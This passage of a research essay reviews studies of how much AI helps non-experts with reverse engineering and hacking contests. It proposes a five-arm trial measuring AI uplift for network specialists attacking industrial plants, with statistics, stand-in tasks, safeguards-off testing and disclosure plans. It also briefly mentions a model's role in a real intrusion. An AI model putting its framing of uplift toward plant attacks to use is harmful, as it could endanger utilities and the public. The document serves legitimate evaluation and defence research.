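Making sense of an unlabelled controller program resembles reverse engineering, in which security researchers work out what a program does without its original source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI helps with this. They recruited 24 self-described experts, averaging six years' experience, and 24 novices, averaging two. Each analysed two programs, one with AI and one without, in a random arrangement. They could read the programs but not run them, much as an attacker with stolen files can study a plant's control program but not test it.

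The researchers scored each person's written explanation out of eight and divided the score by the minutes taken. AI raised the novices' result on this measure by about 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, which brought them close to the experts, who gained little from AI. EURECOM, the French research institute where one of the researchers works, calls AI an "equalizer" in its summary of the study.

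The gain may be much smaller than the headline figure, because elsewhere in the paper Basque and colleagues give the novices' rate without AI as 0.06. They also measured how quickly people understood a program, so a doubled rate does not mean that novices understood twice as much. They found no significant difference between assisted novices and experts, but the groups were small, so this does not prove that the novices were as good.

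How well AI did depended on the type of code. When part of a program used a standard, published algorithm, AI named it accurately 85% of the time, against 66% for people. On the other parts, AI was right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts with AI were much faster on four standard algorithms but much slower on two pieces of custom code. Control programs also mix standard methods with arrangements specific to one site, so AI might help a network specialist recognise an ordinary control loop but be less reliable on changes the plant's engineers have made.

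AI also misled some participants. Three reported a nonexistent security flaw that the AI had suggested, and they spent more than three times the average time on the relevant parts of the program. According to the paper, 20 of the 96 written explanations contained a misunderstanding of some kind, but half of those came from people working without AI. EURECOM's summary makes the problem of AI misleading people sound more common, stating that AI suggestions sent people after false leads in about 20% of sessions.

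The novices in this study were much closer to experts than a network specialist is to a control engineer. They had two years' experience, and the researchers recruited people who had already used language models for reverse engineering. If people need knowledge of a neighbouring field to use AI well, as the experiment at IG suggests, the study is good evidence about reading control programs but much weaker evidence about understanding the physical process. The study also used old models, with GPT-4o as the default, so newer ones would probably do better on the custom code.

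### A contest without random assignment

The largest comparison, and the hardest to interpret, comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest of 36 cybersecurity challenges that the training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that directed AI agents with 958 teams of people working without AI. About 73% of the teams with AI completed at least one challenge, against 46% of the teams without it. Among the teams that completed at least one, those with AI solved 27% of the challenges on average and those without it solved 16%.

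Hack The Box also calculated how much more often AI teams solved each challenge and averaged the results. The advantage was 3.2-fold across all teams but 1.69-fold among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. These results fit the finding that AI helps weaker participants more, although the strongest teams had less room to improve.

Teams decided for themselves whether to use agents, and those that did may have been more experienced or more determined to win. Some of the difference between the groups might therefore have existed without AI. A large number of teams does not correct for this, as randomisation would have. Hack The Box also sells training in using AI for security work, and argues in its report that companies need it.

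Even the result on speed is unclear. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average. Both report that the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human teams. NeuroGrid is reasonable evidence that people can already use agents effectively under pressure, but it cannot show how much the agents added.

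### Which findings apply to plants

AI's help in getting beginners started is the finding most likely to apply to network-skilled attackers. Both RAND and Hong and colleagues found signs of it in very different tasks, and Claude's role in the Monterrey intrusion is consistent with it. A network specialist with a chatbot would probably learn to recognise industrial equipment and understand engineers' vocabulary much faster than one without.

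The low completion rates are a poor guide to what will happen at plants. In IT, agents soon solved the challenges that had defeated people with chatbots. Hong and colleagues' biology participants had to do physical work that an agent could not have done for them. Sending commands to a controller is more like the IT tasks, so a trial of network specialists with today's agents might produce much higher completion rates than either study. Building and testing an attack on spare equipment would be more like the biology work.

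Weaker participants tend to gain more from AI, which also suggests that a network specialist would benefit most in the engineering half of the job. But most of the evidence for this pattern comes from people who were inexperienced in their own field. The employees at IG were experts in one field and outsiders in another, and AI closed the gap in planning but not always in execution. A model may therefore be a good guide for a network specialist to what kinds of damage are possible, but less reliable on whether a particular plan would cause that damage.

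Partial help could still increase the number of attacks on plants. If AI gives network specialists the confidence to attempt deliberate damage without the judgement to achieve it, more of them may try and fail, and even a failed attempt can stop a plant.

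## How a trial could test network specialists on industrial tasks

No published trial has measured how much AI helps network specialists understand a plant, so the design below is a proposal. Its combination of groups and its tasks do not come from published studies, and its results are invented. Citations mark the methods taken from published work.

Participants would spend one supervised day working on a fictional water utility with several pumping stations. They would all receive the same drawings, alarm lists, controller programs and past readings, as if an intruder had already copied them from the utility's office network. This starting point would limit the trial to the engineering part of the job.

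### Five arms

The trial would compare five groups, or arms:

- Network specialists with ordinary internet access.
- Network specialists with the internet and an AI agent that can read the documents and run calculations.
- Mixed teams of one network specialist and one control engineer, with the internet but no AI.
- Control engineers with the internet and the same AI agent.
- The AI agent alone, with the same documents and questions.

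The uplift from AI is the difference in performance between specialists with AI and specialists without it. The difference between mixed teams of specialists and engineers and specialists alone shows how much an engineer helps, which is the gap AI would have to close. A trial without mixed teams could show that AI was useful, but not whether it was useful enough to replace an engineer.

*The Escitalopram versus Electric Current Therapy for Treating Depression Clinical Study (ELECT-TDCS)* has a similar design, comparing an electrical treatment for depression with a drug and a placebo. Up to half of antidepressant trials fail to show that the drug beats a placebo, so two treatments could get similar results because the trial was too insensitive to detect a benefit from either. In the plant trial, the specialists working alone serve the same purpose as the placebo group. If specialists with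 AI matched the mixed teams, the scores of those working alone would show whether AI and the engineers had both helped or the tasks were too easy.

A mixed team of a network specialist and an engineer may do better than a lone specialist just because it has two people. A pilot could check this by pairing some specialists with each other. If a second specialist added little, most of the mixed teams' advantage would be due to engineering knowledge.

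Comparing engineers and network specialists who use the same AI model shows what engineering training still adds. It also gives some idea of what a resentful plant employee could do. However, researchers cannot randomly assign people to be engineers, and the two professions probably differ in age, experience and patience with paperwork, so this comparison is weaker evidence than comparisons between groups of specialists.

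A trial arm in which the agent works alone would show whether the person contributes anything. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people, AI and the combination separately, because a good result from the combination may only be the model's answer passed on by a human. If the agent alone did as well as specialists with AI, the specialists' skill would add little, and if it did better, their involvement would be lowering performance. The UK AI Security Institute already runs agents by themselves on a simulated industrial network, so this arm is technically straightforward. But 60 runs of one model are not equivalent to a sample of 60 people, because they show how much that model varies from run to run, not how other models would perform.

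After handing in their main answers, the two groups of specialists could swap conditions for the last hour. Those who had AI would answer new questions without it, which would show whether it had taught them anything. The other group would use AI to revise their answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which reports a study by Amazon staff and outside experts, measured how AI affected both writing a plan and revising one. In at least one field, the two effects went in opposite directions.

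The organisers would also have to define "ordinary internet access". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind and found that some control groups had only basic internet search while others could consult human experts. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer at the top of the page, so the organisers would have to block those answers for the groups without AI.

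### Measuring the gap

The share of the gap that AI closes is:

(specialists with AI − specialists alone) ÷ (mixed teams − specialists alone)

Each term is a success rate. A share of 0 means AI did not help, and 1 means it helped as much as an engineer did. The share can exceed 1 if AI is more useful than the engineer, or fall below 0 if it misleads people.

In a hypothetical trial, 15% of specialists succeed alone, 40% succeed with AI, and 65% of teams that pair a specialist with an engineer succeed. AI adds 25 percentage points and an engineer adds 50, so AI provides half the gain that an engineer does.

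With 60 participants or teams in each arm, the 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The trial would show that AI helps, but not whether it closes a fifth of the gap or most of it. With 240 in each arm, the interval would narrow to about 0.35 to 0.65.

Clinical researchers and AI researchers already use versions of this measure. Tang, Yu and Tang (2014), in *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*, call theirs the "retention fraction", the share of an established treatment's benefit over a placebo that a new treatment preserves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits Burns and colleagues with "performance gap recovered", which measures how much of its ability a strong model keeps when it learns from a weaker one.

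Tang and colleagues look at the share only if the established treatment has first beaten the placebo. Here, that means mixed teams must first clearly beat specialists alone. If only 25% of the mixed teams in the example had succeeded, their 10-point lead could easily be chance, and the share would be meaningless because its denominator might really be zero. The simplest statistical test can also produce too many false positives when arms are very small. In simulations with 30 or 60 people across all three arms, its false positive rate was typically about 6.5% instead of the intended 5%, and Tang and colleagues recommend alternatives that perform better.

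The organisers should always publish the success rates alongside the share, because the share doesn't measure how dangerous people have become. It would also be 0.5 if the success rates were 1%, 2% and 3%, which would be far less worrying.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the success rate with AI by the rate without it, which gives about 2.7 in the example. Measuring this ratio requires no engineers, so it is much cheaper, but the ratio can't show whether AI could replace one. It also becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign that AI had made people capable of something entirely new, deserving the highest level of scrutiny. That is reasonable if many people succeed with AI, but a single lucky success among 60 would also make the ratio infinite.

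### How many people it would take

The standard formula for the number of participants in each arm, when comparing success rates p₁ and p₂, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists. To detect a rise from 10% to 30%, the trial would need 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04, or about 59 people per arm. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, it would need about 196 per arm.

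Methodologists disagree about whether these settings are strict enough. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, because false findings in a young field set bad precedents. Either change would raise the 59 to about 100, and both together would raise it to about 150. For a trial meant to warn plant owners, higher power seems the better use of extra participants.

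The size of the effect that the trial is designed to detect matters even more. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase in success as an example of the smallest effect that might worry safety researchers. With a starting success rate of 10%, a trial could detect that increase with fewer than 30 people per arm, even at 95% power. But a trial that small would probably miss a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people were attempting attacks.

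With 60 units in each arm, the trial would need 180 network specialists and 120 control engineers. That is large compared with the trials Paskov and colleagues discussed, which had a median of 110 participants, and the engineers would be hard to find. Most of the uncertainty about the share in the invented example comes from the specialists with AI, so doubling that arm to 120 would narrow the interval to about 0.27 to 0.73 without requiring more engineers.

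*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that statistical power matters less in such studies because their main purpose is to describe how people work with AI, though it still favors larger samples. That is a good argument for a pilot in which observers watch perhaps 20 specialists and note where the model's advice goes wrong. Such a pilot could improve the tasks, but it would be too small to estimate with useful precision how much of the gap AI closes.

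### Tasks that stand in for an attack

Participants in the main trial would do safety work that draws on much of the same knowledge as planning an attack, but they would not plan one. In fault diagnosis, they would study the readings and alarms from an incident at the fictional utility and explain what went wrong. In hazard analysis, they would predict what would happen if a given pump, valve or sensor failed, how soon and how severe the effects would be, and which protection would act first.

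The day's questions would cover each layer of plant knowledge:

- **Recognising industrial equipment.** Participants pick out the industrial machines from a list of several hundred on the utility's network and say what they do.
- **Handling controllers.** They read a controller's program and find a mistake that the organisers have put in it.
- **Understanding a type of process.** This is the hazard analysis, which the organisers can check against an engineering simulation.
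- **Knowing the site.** The documents contradict each other in places, and participants get credit for noticing.

RAND advises researchers to focus on bottlenecks, meaning tasks where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For a network specialist with stolen documents, the most likely bottleneck is predicting how the process will behave, so hazard analysis should take up most of the day.

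Hazard analysis resembles offensive planning because both involve reasoning from a disturbance to its consequences. Someone who cannot work out what happens when a pump stops is unlikely to be able to plan deliberate damage to the station. But someone who can might still be unable to plan an attack, because safety reviews often consider one failure at a time, while an attacker may have to defeat several protections at once without alerting the operators. Low scores with AI would therefore be fairly good evidence that AI does not enable such planning, while high scores would be weaker evidence that it does.

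The stand-in tasks could also make AI look more helpful than it would be to an attacker. Engineers have published a lot about diagnosing faults and reviewing hazards, and a model is less likely to refuse a safety question than a request to damage something. The tasks could also understate AI's help, because a safety review has to be thorough and an attack does not. Scoring each participant's best finding separately from the completeness of the review would partly correct for this.

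Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing a safe stand-in task by checking that scores on it predict scores on similar tasks the researchers have not yet used. They propose that the stand-in scores should explain more than a quarter of the variation in the other scores, which is a low bar because it leaves up to three-quarters unexplained.

The trial must also test whether AI's effect on hazard analysis predicts its effect on planning. Finding that the same people do well on both tasks wouldn't show this, because AI might raise hazard scores by reminding people of standard failures without helping them combine failures into a plan.

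A small second study could check whether the hazard analysis is a good stand-in for attack planning. Perhaps 40 vetted professionals, who already test industrial systems with the owners' permission, would do both the hazard analysis and a planning exercise against a simulated plant, half of them with AI. They would know more about plants than the specialists in the main trial, so the result would be only a rough guide. With so few people, the study could show that the stand-in fails badly but could not prove that it works well.

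One fictional utility cannot represent every plant. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on others. Someone who learned from an AI model how water behaves in a pipe might still not understand a refinery, so later trials would have to test different industrial processes.

### Scoring the answers

The organisers would define success before the trial begins. For example, they could require a participant to correctly predict the worst consequence of a failure, estimate its timing to within a factor of two, and name the protection that acts first. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing a single main outcome in advance, so that researchers can't search the results for a flattering one.

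The trial would also score each layer separately to show how much of the gap AI closes in each. AI might close the whole gap in recognising equipment and none of it in understanding the process, and an average of the two would hide the more important result. Partial scores would also provide useful data if few people fully succeed, as happened in the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues. The pilot should set the difficulty so that some specialists succeed alone but most do not.

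Control engineers would score the answers without knowing which trial arm each answer came from. In the Amazon study, two technical experts and two experts on attackers' methods rated each plan, and another expert joined them if two scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends shuffling the answers, removing identifying details and measuring how well the scorers agree.

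Fluent prose could still reveal that a model had written an answer, and scorers might raise its mark for polish or lower it out of suspicion. Participants should therefore fill in short fields, such as a time in minutes or the name of a valve, rather than write essays. Asking scorers afterwards to guess which trial arm each answer came from would show whether the blinding had worked. If an agent's output claims a calculation or check, the organisers should look for it in the computer's own records, as Zhou and colleagues did when scoring each stage of PLCBench.

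Expert-sounding advice does not necessarily produce uplift. Amazon's experts judged at least 19% of the material they rated to be at expert level in each of four weapons fields, but AI improved people's plans enough to meet the study's threshold only in the radiological field. To meet the threshold, the improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans.

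A separate test would measure whether participants can tell right advice from wrong. They would read 20 short pieces of advice about the fictional plant, all written in the same confident style, and say which they would act on. Half would be correct and half would contain a serious error. In another invented example, engineers and specialists both accept 90% of the correct advice, but engineers accept 20% of the wrong advice and specialists accept 80%. A score that counted only the correct advice accepted would rate the two groups as equally capable.

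Half of the specialists with AI should take this test with the model switched on, so that they can ask it to check the advice. The organisers could also search the day's logs for mistakes the model actually made and count how many ended up in people's answers. AI may help specialists less with judging ideas than with getting them. In the experiment at Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI helped mainly by improving the ideas people generated, not by making people better at choosing among them.

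### Recruiting people who know networks but not plants

The best recruits would be professional penetration testers. Their motives differ from an attacker's, but researchers cannot recruit real attackers. Paskov and colleagues describe how cost leads researchers to use substitutes, such as law students in place of lawyers. Computing students would be a poor substitute for penetration testers.

Amazon's researchers set a minimum and a maximum for what participants could know. In chemistry, for example, people needed at least one college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. For network specialists, the minimum could be passing a practical intrusion test. The maximum would exclude anyone who had worked in a plant or studied control or process engineering. A short quiz would identify people who had learned the subject in other ways, such as through a hobby or a parent's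 job. A strict maximum makes the group slightly unrepresentative, since some real intruders will have picked up a little engineering.

The engineers need screening too, because weak engineers would make AI appear to close a larger share of the gap than it does. They should have several years' experience with water systems, since an engineer from a power station might know little more about pumping water than the specialists do.

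Organisers would measure network skill and experience with AI beforehand, group similar people together, and assign them to arms at random within each group. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that complete newcomers to AI may show little uplift because they do not know how to use it, so everyone could practise with the agent for an hour on an unrelated task before learning which arm they were in. An hour's practice still wouldn't match the advantage of attackers who use AI every day.

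Participants may also cheat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, warns that the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that performance bonuses increase the temptation. But without bonuses, participants may not try as hard as an attacker would. Running the trial in a single day, on locked-down laptops in a supervised room, would remove most opportunities to cheat, so the organisers could offer bonuses with less risk of cheating. Paskov and colleagues also report the idea of an amnesty that lets participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

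### Safeguards and ageing models

The main trial should run with the model's safeguards off, because the disputed claim is about what models know. The results would then come closer to showing what someone could do with a downloadable model of similar ability, or after finding a way round the refusals. With safeguards on, the trial would measure what an ordinary customer can get from the model. Comparing the two settings would be informative only in the planning exercise, because safety questions about a fictional pumping station should trigger few refusals even with safeguards on.

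Only the developer of a commercial model can switch off its safeguards, so the organisers would depend on a company with an interest in the result. Before the trial starts, the organisers should get the right to publish in writing. They should also disclose any money or free access they receive.

Models can also change during a trial. A practitioner running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that its model had begun refusing more requests after an update and the earlier version was no longer available. The developer should therefore guarantee one fixed version until the last participant has finished.

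Even a corrected trial would soon be out of date. Sperisen and colleagues reported that agents solved RAND's challenges within months of the human trial. Repeating the trial with 300 people for every new model is unrealistic, but repeating the agent-alone arm is cheap. If a new agent scored much higher than the one in the trial, the organisers would have good reason to test people again. They would have to keep the tasks secret, or later models might learn the answers in training.

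Vaccaro and colleagues suggest going further, by using each new model's scores on standard tests to predict the uplift it would give people. Working out how scores relate to uplift would require results from several human trials, and there are none for industrial plants.

### Handling dangerous results

The fictional utility should not closely resemble any real one, and participants should leave their notes behind. The main trial would still teach some people about pumping stations, but nothing that a plant would keep secret in its own safety training. The planning exercise is riskier, so the organisers should run it in a controlled facility with no connection to outside networks and limit it to people who already do such work legitimately.

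Amazon's study relied on experts to judge whether plans would work, because nobody could ethically carry them out. A plant trial could rely less on expert judgment, because software can safely simulate a plan's effects on water and pumps. Experts would still have to judge whether the simulation was realistic and what operators would do.

Before anyone sees the results, an independent board that includes plant engineers and security officials should decide what to publish. It could safely release the success rates for each arm and layer, their uncertainty, the model's version, the time allowed and how the organisers chose participants. Only vetted researchers, the developer and the responsible agencies would receive the plans, the conversations that produced them and the details of any weakness in the model's safeguards. Paskov and colleagues call this tiered access. Vaccaro and colleagues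 also propose that government AI safety institutes keep a secure register of trial designs, so that auditors can check what researchers planned without making dangerous methods public.

Outsiders cannot check judgements about plans they are not allowed to read. Publishing the full results of the safer tasks would partly make up for this. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that AI companies often do not report whether participants had a day or a week, a detail that poses no security risk.

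If the trial found substantial uplift, the researchers should tell the developer first and allow a fixed period for a response. After finding uplift in the radiological field, Amazon retrained its model and updated its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. That approach works for an unreleased model but would not address the risk from a downloadable model containing the same knowledge. Plant owners would need to hear about that risk promptly so they could add physical protections.

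### What each view predicts

If plant knowledge still has to come from engineers, the trial should show mixed teams doing much better than specialists with AI at understanding the process and the site. It should also show specialists accepting a lot of bad advice from the AI, and engineers with AI doing well where specialists with AI fail.

A trial with 60 units per arm could not firmly establish that AI closes only a negligible share of the gap between specialists and mixed teams. If AI raised specialists' success only from 15% to 20% while mixed teams reached 65%, the share would be 0.1, but the interval would run from below zero to about 0.36. Supporters of this view would need a larger trial and have to say in advance how small a share counts as negligible. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this kind of test over treating a statistically insignificant result as proof of safety.

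If language models already do the engineer's part, specialists with AI, or the agent alone, should do nearly as well as the mixed teams on process questions. Success by the agent alone would support this view even if the specialists learned nothing and could not recognise bad advice. Showing that AI matches the mixed teams would also take a large trial. If specialists with AI and mixed teams both succeeded 65% of the time, a trial with 60 units per arm would show only that AI probably closes at least two-thirds of the gap between specialists without AI and mixed teams.

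If attackers seldom need an engineer, specialists working alone should do about as well as mixed teams, leaving little or no gap to close. This is most likely for questions about stopping a station and least likely for questions about lasting damage, so the organisers should score the two separately. A small gap on stoppages and a large one on damage would support this view for stoppages and leave the other two views as possible explanations for damage. However, no trial can show how many attackers would be satisfied with a stoppage, because that depends on what they want.
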